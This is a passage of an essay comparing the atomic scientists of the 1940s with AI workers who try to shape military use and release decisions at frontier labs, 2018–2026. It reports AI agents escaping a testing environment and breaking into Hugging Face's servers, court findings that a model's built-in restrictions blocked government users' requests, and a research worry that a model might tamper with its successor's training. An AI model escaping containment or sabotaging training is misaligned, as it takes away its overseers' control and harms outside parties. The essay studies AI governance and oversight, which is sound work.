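Ord proposes that the government should have commissioned advice from the scientists, without any duty to follow it. He points to a precedent in RAND, the research institute that advised the US military during the Cold War. Commissioned advice would have made it harder for officials to overlook the arms race. It might also have reached them in 1943 or 1944, when the default of using the bomb was weaker.

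But officials can use advisers as cover. *Advice and Dissent*, a book of case studies on American science advisers, finds that officials learned to use advisers to mislead the public and Congress about the technical basis for decisions. The Interim Committee's secretary did something similar within the government in 1946, when he cited the existence of the Scientific Panel as a reason for not having sent Szilard's petition to Truman. Advisers can also be wrong. Ord credits the atomic scientists with foresight and some notable successes, but concludes that their efforts to shape events did not obviously do good overall.

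*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) presents RAND itself as a warning. In the late 1950s its analysts, including Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Secret forecasts predicted several hundred Soviet missiles by about 1960. A 1961 intelligence estimate found four, when the United States had about forty. The analysts had excellent access and worked extremely hard, but the secret estimates they relied on were wrong.

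Belfield sees the same mistake in the Manhattan Project, since the German government decided against a full-scale effort in 1942. He worries that people concerned about AI will one day support a rushed national project to build artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level abilities in every area) because they believe a rival is about to build it. He thinks the most likely version is an American project driven by fear of a Chinese one. He advises experts to check that the race is real, to be wary when someone insists on secrecy, and not to give up their power too easily.

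Belfield argues that the atomic scientists had the most leverage between 1939 and 1943, when they were hardest to replace. Fear of Germany led them to use that leverage to get the bomb built faster, and they attached almost no conditions to their help.

Readers of the essay objected that Belfield was judging with hindsight and had concentrated on cases that fitted his argument. Governments have also underestimated their rivals, as the Americans did when they expected the Soviet bomb to take a decade. Belfield replied that he was telling a cautionary tale, not claiming that imagined races are the more common error. He also accepts that, given what they knew, the scientists were arguably right to join. He and a commenter both point out that neither programme stopped when the race turned out to be imagined, and the objection about hindsight does not apply to this point.

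Belfield thinks leaving, or threatening to leave, can be a powerful way to shape outcomes. Scientists rarely tried it, even after losing an argument. Several who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 went on to work on it. Ellsberg believed the only person who left that programme was his father, a factory designer who kept his reason secret.

### How AI differs from the bomb

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. She sorts them by the problem they address: the early development of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. None of these categories is about how the people who build a technology can influence its use, although a few of the works discuss Szilard's efforts. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ,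 because it is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. She also repeats Zaidi and Dafoe's warning that the bomb is a single case. The same warning applies to lessons about leverage, which also have to allow for at least five differences between the bomb and AI.

A physicist who disliked the Army's plans could not do the same work for another employer. An AI researcher can often move to a competing frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The company would then lose the researcher to a rival, so a threat to leave carries more weight than Rotblat's departure did. But competition also weakens each company's position with a government, because if one company refuses to supply it, another may agree, whereas the Army had no alternative to Los Alamos.

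**Public debate.** Unlike the atomic scientists, who could do so only after Hiroshima, AI researchers can talk to journalists and legislators about the dangers of their work before the important decisions are made. This gives them more leverage, but perhaps less than the scientists' success in 1945–46 suggests, because by then everyone had seen what the bomb could do. Hatz notes that there is no comparable agreement about the risks of AI. Public debate also helps less where the use is secret, as military uses often are.

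**Peacetime law.** Groves had wartime censors and his own investigators, and he once considered having Szilard interned. A technology company has no such powers. Its employees can resign and explain why, within the limits of their contracts and of laws on classified information. This makes both persuasion and refusal safer, but that safety depends on peace. Ord's 2022 list of differences between nuclear weapons and AI begins with the fact that the world was not on the brink of total war.

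**Repeated releases.** The objectors of 1945 had one chance to prevent the first use of the bomb, whereas a frontier lab repeatedly decides whether to release a model or let a particular customer use it. People who lose one argument can return to the next with evidence of what happened, and can press for standing rules in the meantime. On balance this helps them, but each release also brings in customers and revenue, which commit the company further, and each may look too minor to fight over. A broad contract can also remove the later decisions, much as the order of 25 July 1945 allowed further atomic attacks without new approval from Washington.

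Everyone who understood the bomb knew what it was for, but someone who improves a general AI model may contribute to medical research, office software and weapons planning, and cannot withhold that work from one use without withholding it from the others. This makes refusal by individual researchers less effective. A company is better placed to refuse because it can turn away one customer or forbid one use and still sell the model to everyone else.

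AI researchers may also find it harder to persuade people. Windows on Theory points out that physicists could estimate the power of an atomic bomb years before anyone built one, whereas nobody can predict with similar confidence what future AI systems will be able to do. The Franck committee could base its warning about an arms race on known physics and some political judgement. AI researchers who object to a release often have to rely on tests of the model and disputed forecasts, which an unwilling manager or official can more easily dismiss.

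## 2018 to 2026: AI workers and military use of their models

### Google gives up Project Maven

In 2018 Google's employees got their company to drop a military contract, which is more than the Met Lab's objectors achieved. Under the contract, Google supplied some of the software for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. After Google's role became public in March 2018, about 4,000 employees eventually signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They said that Google should not be in the business of war, and asked him to cancel the contract and promise that the company would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen employees resigned.

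On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Six days later Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. It would still work with armed forces on things like cybersecurity and search and rescue. That October Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

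The employees had several advantages. Greene reportedly said the contract was worth only $9 million, and Google could leave by letting it lapse. Machine-learning researchers were scarce, and rival companies wanted to hire them. The employees were also appealing to their own managers, who could settle the matter without asking the government.

The protest had much less effect on the Pentagon. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the work, and Maven grew into a system that helps the military find and choose targets. Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 the company removed the passages on weapons and surveillance. Two of its senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote in a post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development. Google was free to withdraw the pledge because it was only company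 policy.

### Anthropic's two limits

The larger dispute of 2026 began with a company's own refusal. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time and gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force.

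In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, which covered autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, spent three months exchanging emails and draft contract terms. Amodei based his case mainly on how the models behave. He said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be very serious, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not foreseen. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

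On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" clause, so Anthropic would now have needed an exception to a general rule. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and who "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it still refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps obtain Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

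Amodei answered on the 26th that Anthropic could not in good conscience agree. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and called the decision final.

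The break with Anthropic was less final than he made it sound. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". In April senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. The government wanted Anthropic's technology throughout, but disagreed with the company about the conditions for using it.

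### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company had to challenge each declaration in a different court. Both cases began on 9 March.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures within weeks, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but Lin found undisputed evidence that the company had no technical means of doing so. She concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by acting to punish Anthropic for criticising them in public. She also said that the Pentagon was free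 to choose a different supplier.

The appeals court in Washington, which heard the case under the other law, was much more deferential, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtained AI during a war. The United States had been at war with Iran since 28 February, the day after Trump's order.

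On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the company and the Pentagon had argued over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. It accepted Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon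 designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The two rulings conflict less on the facts than they seem to. Lin was right that Anthropic could not remotely switch off Claude on a military network. But a model can also refuse a request because of how its developer trained it, which requires no remote access. There is little evidence that this had happened in military work. The incident that Lin's order discusses involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

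Anthropic's backers in the Washington case included 149 former judges, former secretaries of the armed services, retired senior officers and Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary. The docket lists one brief on the government's side, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Anthropic still lost, as the advisers of 1949 had lost over the hydrogen bomb despite being united.

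By then the Pentagon was well into replacing Claude. On 3 September a senior official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, takes those comments as a sign that the administration was not fully agreed about the company. Eight days later Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described a fast-tracked migration to models that other suppliers had tuned for military work. On 20 October Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, more than a month after Hegseth's deadline. The change took nearly eight months, although Hegseth had called Anthropic easy to replace.

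Lin's ruling lets Anthropic do business with the rest of the government and lets military contractors use Claude in work outside their military contracts. The Washington ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. A win there would remove the label but would not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude again or to accept the two limits.

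### Staff at the rival companies

Hegseth's remark about other vendors showed Anthropic's weakness, which some of its competitors' employees also saw. In the last days before the deadline, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to refuse the Pentagon the same two uses. If every leading company had refused, Hegseth would have had to accept the limits, compel a company to supply him or use a weaker model.

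OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said the deal included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a memo to his staff as "safety theater". In March a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. By then Anthropic was already under the ban, and the brief could help only by persuading judges.

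Google followed in April with a contract for classified military work. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI on classified networks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that they covered eight companies, including Google. Hegseth's January order requires such contracts to allow any lawful use.

In September The Intercept published contract records under the headline "The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No". If the headline is a fair description, the Pentagon was trying to remove a limit that contracts do not control, the model's refusals. A developer's training decisions stay in the model wherever it runs and can lead it to refuse a task even when nobody at the company is watching. The engineers at Los Alamos had similarly influenced the bomb's use through its design.

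In June a Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts, saying that the company's management had "lost its moral compass" and that the decision had become "unavoidable" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). In October two researchers left DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The BBC reported that others had left or were preparing to leave.

One of the two was Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had joined in 2023 and worked on routing electricity more efficiently through power grids. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she first began to doubt her place in the company when she learned of Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military. The day after Google announced its classified contract, she stopped work, using sick leave and holiday. In her resignation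 letter, she asked colleagues to "stay human". She also wrote that she no longer expected the technology to do more good than harm, so changing the Pentagon contract alone might not have kept her.

Unlike Joseph Rotblat in 1944, Liguori could send her reasons for leaving to the whole laboratory and then explain them to a journalist, with no one like Groves to stop her. But she too left after her employer had committed itself, and she worked on electricity grids, so her departure did little to hinder the military contract. The resignations have had no visible effect on Google's agreements so far.

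### The letter of June 2026

In June, a different group, made up of more than 30 people from industry and universities, petitioned the administration to lift its restriction on an Anthropic model, Kelley (2026) reports in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*. The model was apparently Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched for general use on 9 June, about a week before the petition. In April, Anthropic itself had limited Mythos to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

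The signers cited international competition and the need to patch weaknesses in computer networks, and the administration already cared about both. Two weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order setting up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity (Stassis 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). The letter resembled the lobbying of 1939 more than the petition of 1945, because the signers were telling the government how to get something it wanted.

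The letter's effect is unclear. In November Anthropic released a newer version, Fable 5.2, so the government evidently did not keep this line of models off the market for long. But Anthropic and the customers waiting to use the model also had strong reasons to press for release, and the government might have lifted the restriction without the letter.

### What a developer can see

When ordinary customers use Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes step in. For military use on classified networks, Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, who test it and put it on their own systems. From then on, Anthropic cannot see what users type. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the tool cannot block anything. The model does not change by itself, and Anthropic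 cannot alter it or shut it down. To change its behaviour, the company has to train a new model and persuade the customer to install it.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's limits on military use of its models as "purely contractual". Anthropic could object to a breach only if it learned of one from the customer, a contractor or the press.

Asking questions was also risky. One of the grounds in Michael's memorandum was that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. Michael later explained that an executive had made a comment to a company that supplies operational software to the Pentagon. The government's records do not show whether the executive was concerned about ethics, the law or Claude's ability to do the job. Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to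 that use. A supplier that learns about secret operations only through its business partners now has a reason not to ask them about those operations.

In the war with Iran, Palantir's Maven system, which grew out of the project Google had left, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026).

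Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Trump's order banning Claude allowed six months to phase it out, so the military could keep using it in a war that began the day after the order. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision on a strike and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

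Amodei's answer is not evidence that Claude helped choose the school, and such help would not necessarily have broken the contract. Anthropic had ruled out lethal autonomous warfare, but a strike that an officer approves presumably does not count as autonomous, even if the officer relied heavily on a machine's list of targets. The company had fought for months over two prohibited uses, but the use that may have mattered most in the spring of 2026 was probably one it permitted. Without knowing what Claude did, Anthropic could not tell whether permitting that use had been a mistake.

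Anthropic could negotiate terms before it handed over the model, which the Met Lab's physicists never could. Afterwards it knew little more than they had about how the military would use its work. Another advantage AI workers seemed to have over the scientists of 1945 was that they could approach each decision with evidence of what had happened after the last one. That advantage is weaker when the model runs on a classified network, because the customer holds the evidence.

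### Should engineers have a say over military use?

The strongest argument against Anthropic's position is that voters elect the president and Congress to decide how the country fights, and can remove them, but nobody elects an AI company. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The Washington appeals court made the argument in more measured terms, saying that "in our Republic" balancing the risks was up to the President and the Secretary of War.

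Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects on practical grounds to a supplier that stays inside essential military systems while reserving control over lawful uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what the system will do. This worry had some basis. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. A general who had to do that during an operation would be sharing a military decision with a private firm.

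But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its terms of use, and those terms are a weak veto when the customer can go elsewhere. Anthropic said it would not supply Claude for autonomous weapons, but it never claimed that the Pentagon must not build them. The democratic argument supports the government's right to reject that offer and buy from someone else, but it does not obviously support penalising the company in its dealings with everyone else, which Lin objected to.

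The Pentagon's position also depends heavily on the word "lawful." If Amodei is right that Congress did not foresee what AI can do when it wrote surveillance law, then it has not yet decided whether to allow AI surveillance of this kind, and an official who relies on that gap is not carrying out the voters' decision any more than the company is. Congress could fix this by legislating. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because voters cannot judge uses of AI that they never hear about.

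The objection is stronger against some kinds of protest than others. Szilard's petitioners asked the President to decide and gave him reasons, and Liguori withdrew only her own labour. Neither took a decision away from an elected government. But if a company supplied something the military could not get anywhere else, its refusal could amount to a veto over policy. The harder a supplier is to replace, the more effective its refusal is and the stronger the democratic case against refusing.

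Officials do want companies to use their judgement in some matters. In June Michael said that AI developers had a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about models that hackers and foreign adversaries could turn into weapons, and gave Mythos as an example. So the Pentagon expects developers to foresee dangerous uses of their models by others, but to let the government decide how it uses them itself.

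### Timing, commitment and deference

Late objections, prior commitment and deference to those in charge all limited the scientists' influence in 1945. The table shows whether the same factors were present in the recent cases.

| Attempt | Timing | Commitment | Deference | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff against Maven, 2018 | Before the contract came up for renewal | Low, since the contract was small | Managers gave way to staff | Google withdrew its weapons pledge in 2025 and signed a classified contract in 2026 |
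| Anthropic's two limits, 2025–26 | Before the new contract, but with Claude already in use | High after Hegseth's order of 9 January | One court deferred to the executive, the other did not | The Pentagon has replaced Claude, and the case continues |
| Letter and brief by Google and OpenAI staff, 2026 | The letter came before their employers signed, the brief after OpenAI had | Rising, as their employers wanted the contracts | Their employers accepted the Pentagon's terms | Google is one of eight companies with agreements for classified networks |
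| Resignations at Google, 2026 | After Google had signed | High | Google left military use to the Pentagon | No visible effect |
| Letter on an Anthropic model, June 2026 | Within about a week of the launch | Low, since a restriction is easy to lift | The signers appealed to the government's own aims | A newer version is on sale, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the letter |

Timing explains the resignations best, but it is a poor explanation for Anthropic's defeat, because the company had put its limits into the contract from the start and raised its objections months before the deadline. The case counts against the view that the scientists of 1945 failed mainly because they spoke up too late.

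Commitment fits better, though the Pentagon's was of a different kind from Groves's $2 billion. The Pentagon had spent little on Claude by military standards, but it had committed itself to a rule, which Hegseth had announced to every supplier, and then to a public threat. If it had given way, the other companies would have learned that they could ask for exceptions too. Michael's email of 4 March suggests that a deal was still possible even then, so the commitment was strong but not absolute.

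In 1945 senior officials deferred to the people who had built the weapon. In 2026 officials overruled the people who had built the model, who had told them it was not reliable enough for certain uses. The appeals court, ruling during a war, deferred to the officials, as did the companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms. Lin's ruling shows that judges do not always defer, and Szilard had no court that could have ordered Groves to leave him alone. But Lin could protect only the company's right to refuse and to complain about it, and could not give the company any say over what the military did with somebody else's model.

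### A company's refusal and its employees' protest

These cases differ because a company and its employees have different things to withhold. Anthropic could withhold a model that the military was already using and liked. Doing so put pressure on the Pentagon, which spent months finding substitutes. It was also expensive for Anthropic, which estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A company that could not afford the loss, or whose owners cared less about the limits, would probably have signed.

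Employees can withhold only their work, and only from their employer. To change how the military uses AI, they have to persuade the company to refuse, and that refusal then has to change what the government does. Google's staff persuaded the company in 2018, but its refusal had no such effect because Palantir was willing to do the work. Anthropic refused without needing pressure from its employees, but this also failed because OpenAI and others were willing to take its place. In 2026, Google's staff failed to persuade the company.

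The February open letter was the only one of these attempts that tried to deal with the problem of substitutes. If its signers could get their own companies to refuse the same two uses, they would not need to persuade the Pentagon. But they had only a few days to convince managers to turn down a valuable contract, just as their main competitor was giving one up. Google's employees in 2018 wanted their company to let a small contract expire, and they had about a year before it did.

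## 2023 to 2026: AI researchers and release decisions inside companies

### The threat to quit that worked

In November 2023, OpenAI employees made the company reverse a decision within five days by threatening to leave. On November 17, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Early the next week, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Late on November 21, OpenAI announced his return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

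The staff could do this because they were hard to replace and nearly all of them acted together. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not run the company without them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire them, and it already had the computers and the rights to OpenAI's technology that they would need to continue their work. Many also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt.

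Employees who want to hold back a model lack most of these advantages. A delay would usually cost them money, whereas Altman's return protected their financial interests, and a rival is unlikely to hire hundreds of people who want to release models more slowly. It is also doubtful that the 2023 dispute was about caution. The board gave the staff almost no reasons for dismissing Altman, and a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted to remove Altman and then signed the letter demanding his return.

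On paper, the directors could have stopped any release, because their nonprofit board controlled the business. But Helen Toner, one of those who left, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. Like Truman in July 1945, the directors had a veto but lacked the information they needed to use it.

### 2024: a rushed test and the right to warn

When OpenAI released its model GPT-4o in May 2024, some of its safety staff thought the testing had been rushed. In July, The Washington Post reported that they had felt pressured to finish the tests in about a week, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. OpenAI denied cutting corners. The complaints became public two months after the release, too late to delay it.

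Former employees had a financial reason to keep quiet about such things, whereas the Army had relied on the Espionage Act to silence its scientists. OpenAI had required people who left to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. For some, those shares were worth millions of dollars. After Vox published the terms in May 2024, Altman apologised and the company released former staff from the promise.

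On 4 June thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. They asked AI companies to drop such agreements, to tolerate open criticism, and to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent body. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after those routes had failed. None of these measures would have given employees a say in what their companies released.

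OpenAI had just set up a Safety and Security Committee of its board. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the committee's task was to make recommendations to the full board. In September 2024 OpenAI gave it authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee's members are directors, though, so a researcher who wants a release delayed has to persuade them.

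Going to the board could be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, sent the board a memo on how poorly the company protected its secrets from foreign spies, and said he received a formal warning for it (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #8*). OpenAI later fired him. By his account, the company's stated reason was that he had shown three outside researchers a planning document, which he had first checked for sensitive information. OpenAI said his warnings to the board had not led to his departure. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for more powerful AI, left that autumn, partly because of limits on what he could publish, Obsolete reports.

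### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic made a similar announcement about its own models around the same time. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

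After the break-in, 1,171 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They argued that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. Their reasoning was close to the Franck committee's, and far more people signed. But they asked only for the means to slow down later, and they addressed a government rather than their employers, so executives could sign without giving up any releases.

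Some researchers went further and resigned. Jacob Coxon, who had done research for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic on 8 September, saying that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits him with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to back the same bill. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Congress had passed neither bill by early December.

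Coxon's departure hardly slowed Anthropic's research, just as Rotblat's had hardly slowed work on the bomb, but Coxon, unlike Rotblat, was free to say why he had left. Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains that he made the move because competition leads every company to spend too little on safety. At METR, he could keep using his knowledge of AI safety without working for a company that profits from releasing models.

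On 12 September Altman promised that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Anthropic had made a similar promise a little earlier. It is hard to know how much credit the researchers deserve for this. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) links Altman's pledge to the details of the Hugging Face break-in and to Anthropic's example. The break-in would have embarrassed OpenAI even if no one had resigned, though Coxon made it harder for either company to wait for the news to pass. Both companies offered more scrutiny but did not offer to hold back a model, and both released new ones in November.

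### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident with another nonprofit, Redwood Research.

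OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and called this a breach of trust. In a statement carried by the Associated Press and printed in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR, for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that each had violated policies more than once and the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has not published what they did.

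The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, in person and never in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had needed the account for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access afterwards, but that it never did. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that all three also deny being the source of a September article about how hard it was to monitor OpenAI's newest model, Astra.

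Outsiders cannot settle this from what is public. The variety of reasons fits OpenAI's claim that the case was about more than METR, but one would also expect it if managers had been looking for grounds. METR declined to comment. Korbak's position was awkward on either account. His job was to explain the company's failures to outsiders, so he had to judge every day what was sensitive, and the company could later decide that he had judged wrongly. In July 1945, Groves looked for a security breach by Szilard and found none. That episode shows how easily a secrecy charge can be turned against a critic, but it is not evidence that OpenAI did so.

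The three wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership that the firings were making colleagues afraid to speak. Colleagues could be afraid even if OpenAI's account is right, since employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot tell what is safe to say. A research leader at OpenAI replied in a memo that the company did not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the three on what it should do next.

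The former employees had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to stop working with METR or to limit what outside auditors could see. OpenAI did not stop working with METR, and on 16 November it named METR as one of four organisations that would place staff inside the company. The fear about limits on what auditors could see came closer to what happened.

### Who can see a model before its release

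Outsiders used to test a model after training had finished, shortly before it went on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A company's own staff and agents may use a model for months before the public does, and some of the worst risks could arise then. For example, a model might try to tamper with its successor's training. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it.

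The bomb could do its intended damage only when someone dropped it. But if Apollo Research is right, an AI system could cause harm through a company's internal use before it is released, and researchers who concentrate on the release decision may be objecting too late. A company decides on internal use by itself, often without telling anyone outside, and there may be no launch date for objectors to work towards.

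OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the other three assessors as Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, and they may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to bring OpenAI in before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors could ask to speak to others, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

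Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition, under which Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from conversations unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may report the refusal. Mowshowitz considers the programme welcome, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but plainly short of what Altman pledged. METR's part seems stronger, because it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and set its own priorities within that run.

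Anthropic's arrangement is more open. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the company has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what the researchers publish, but it can demand redactions in categories agreed beforehand. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

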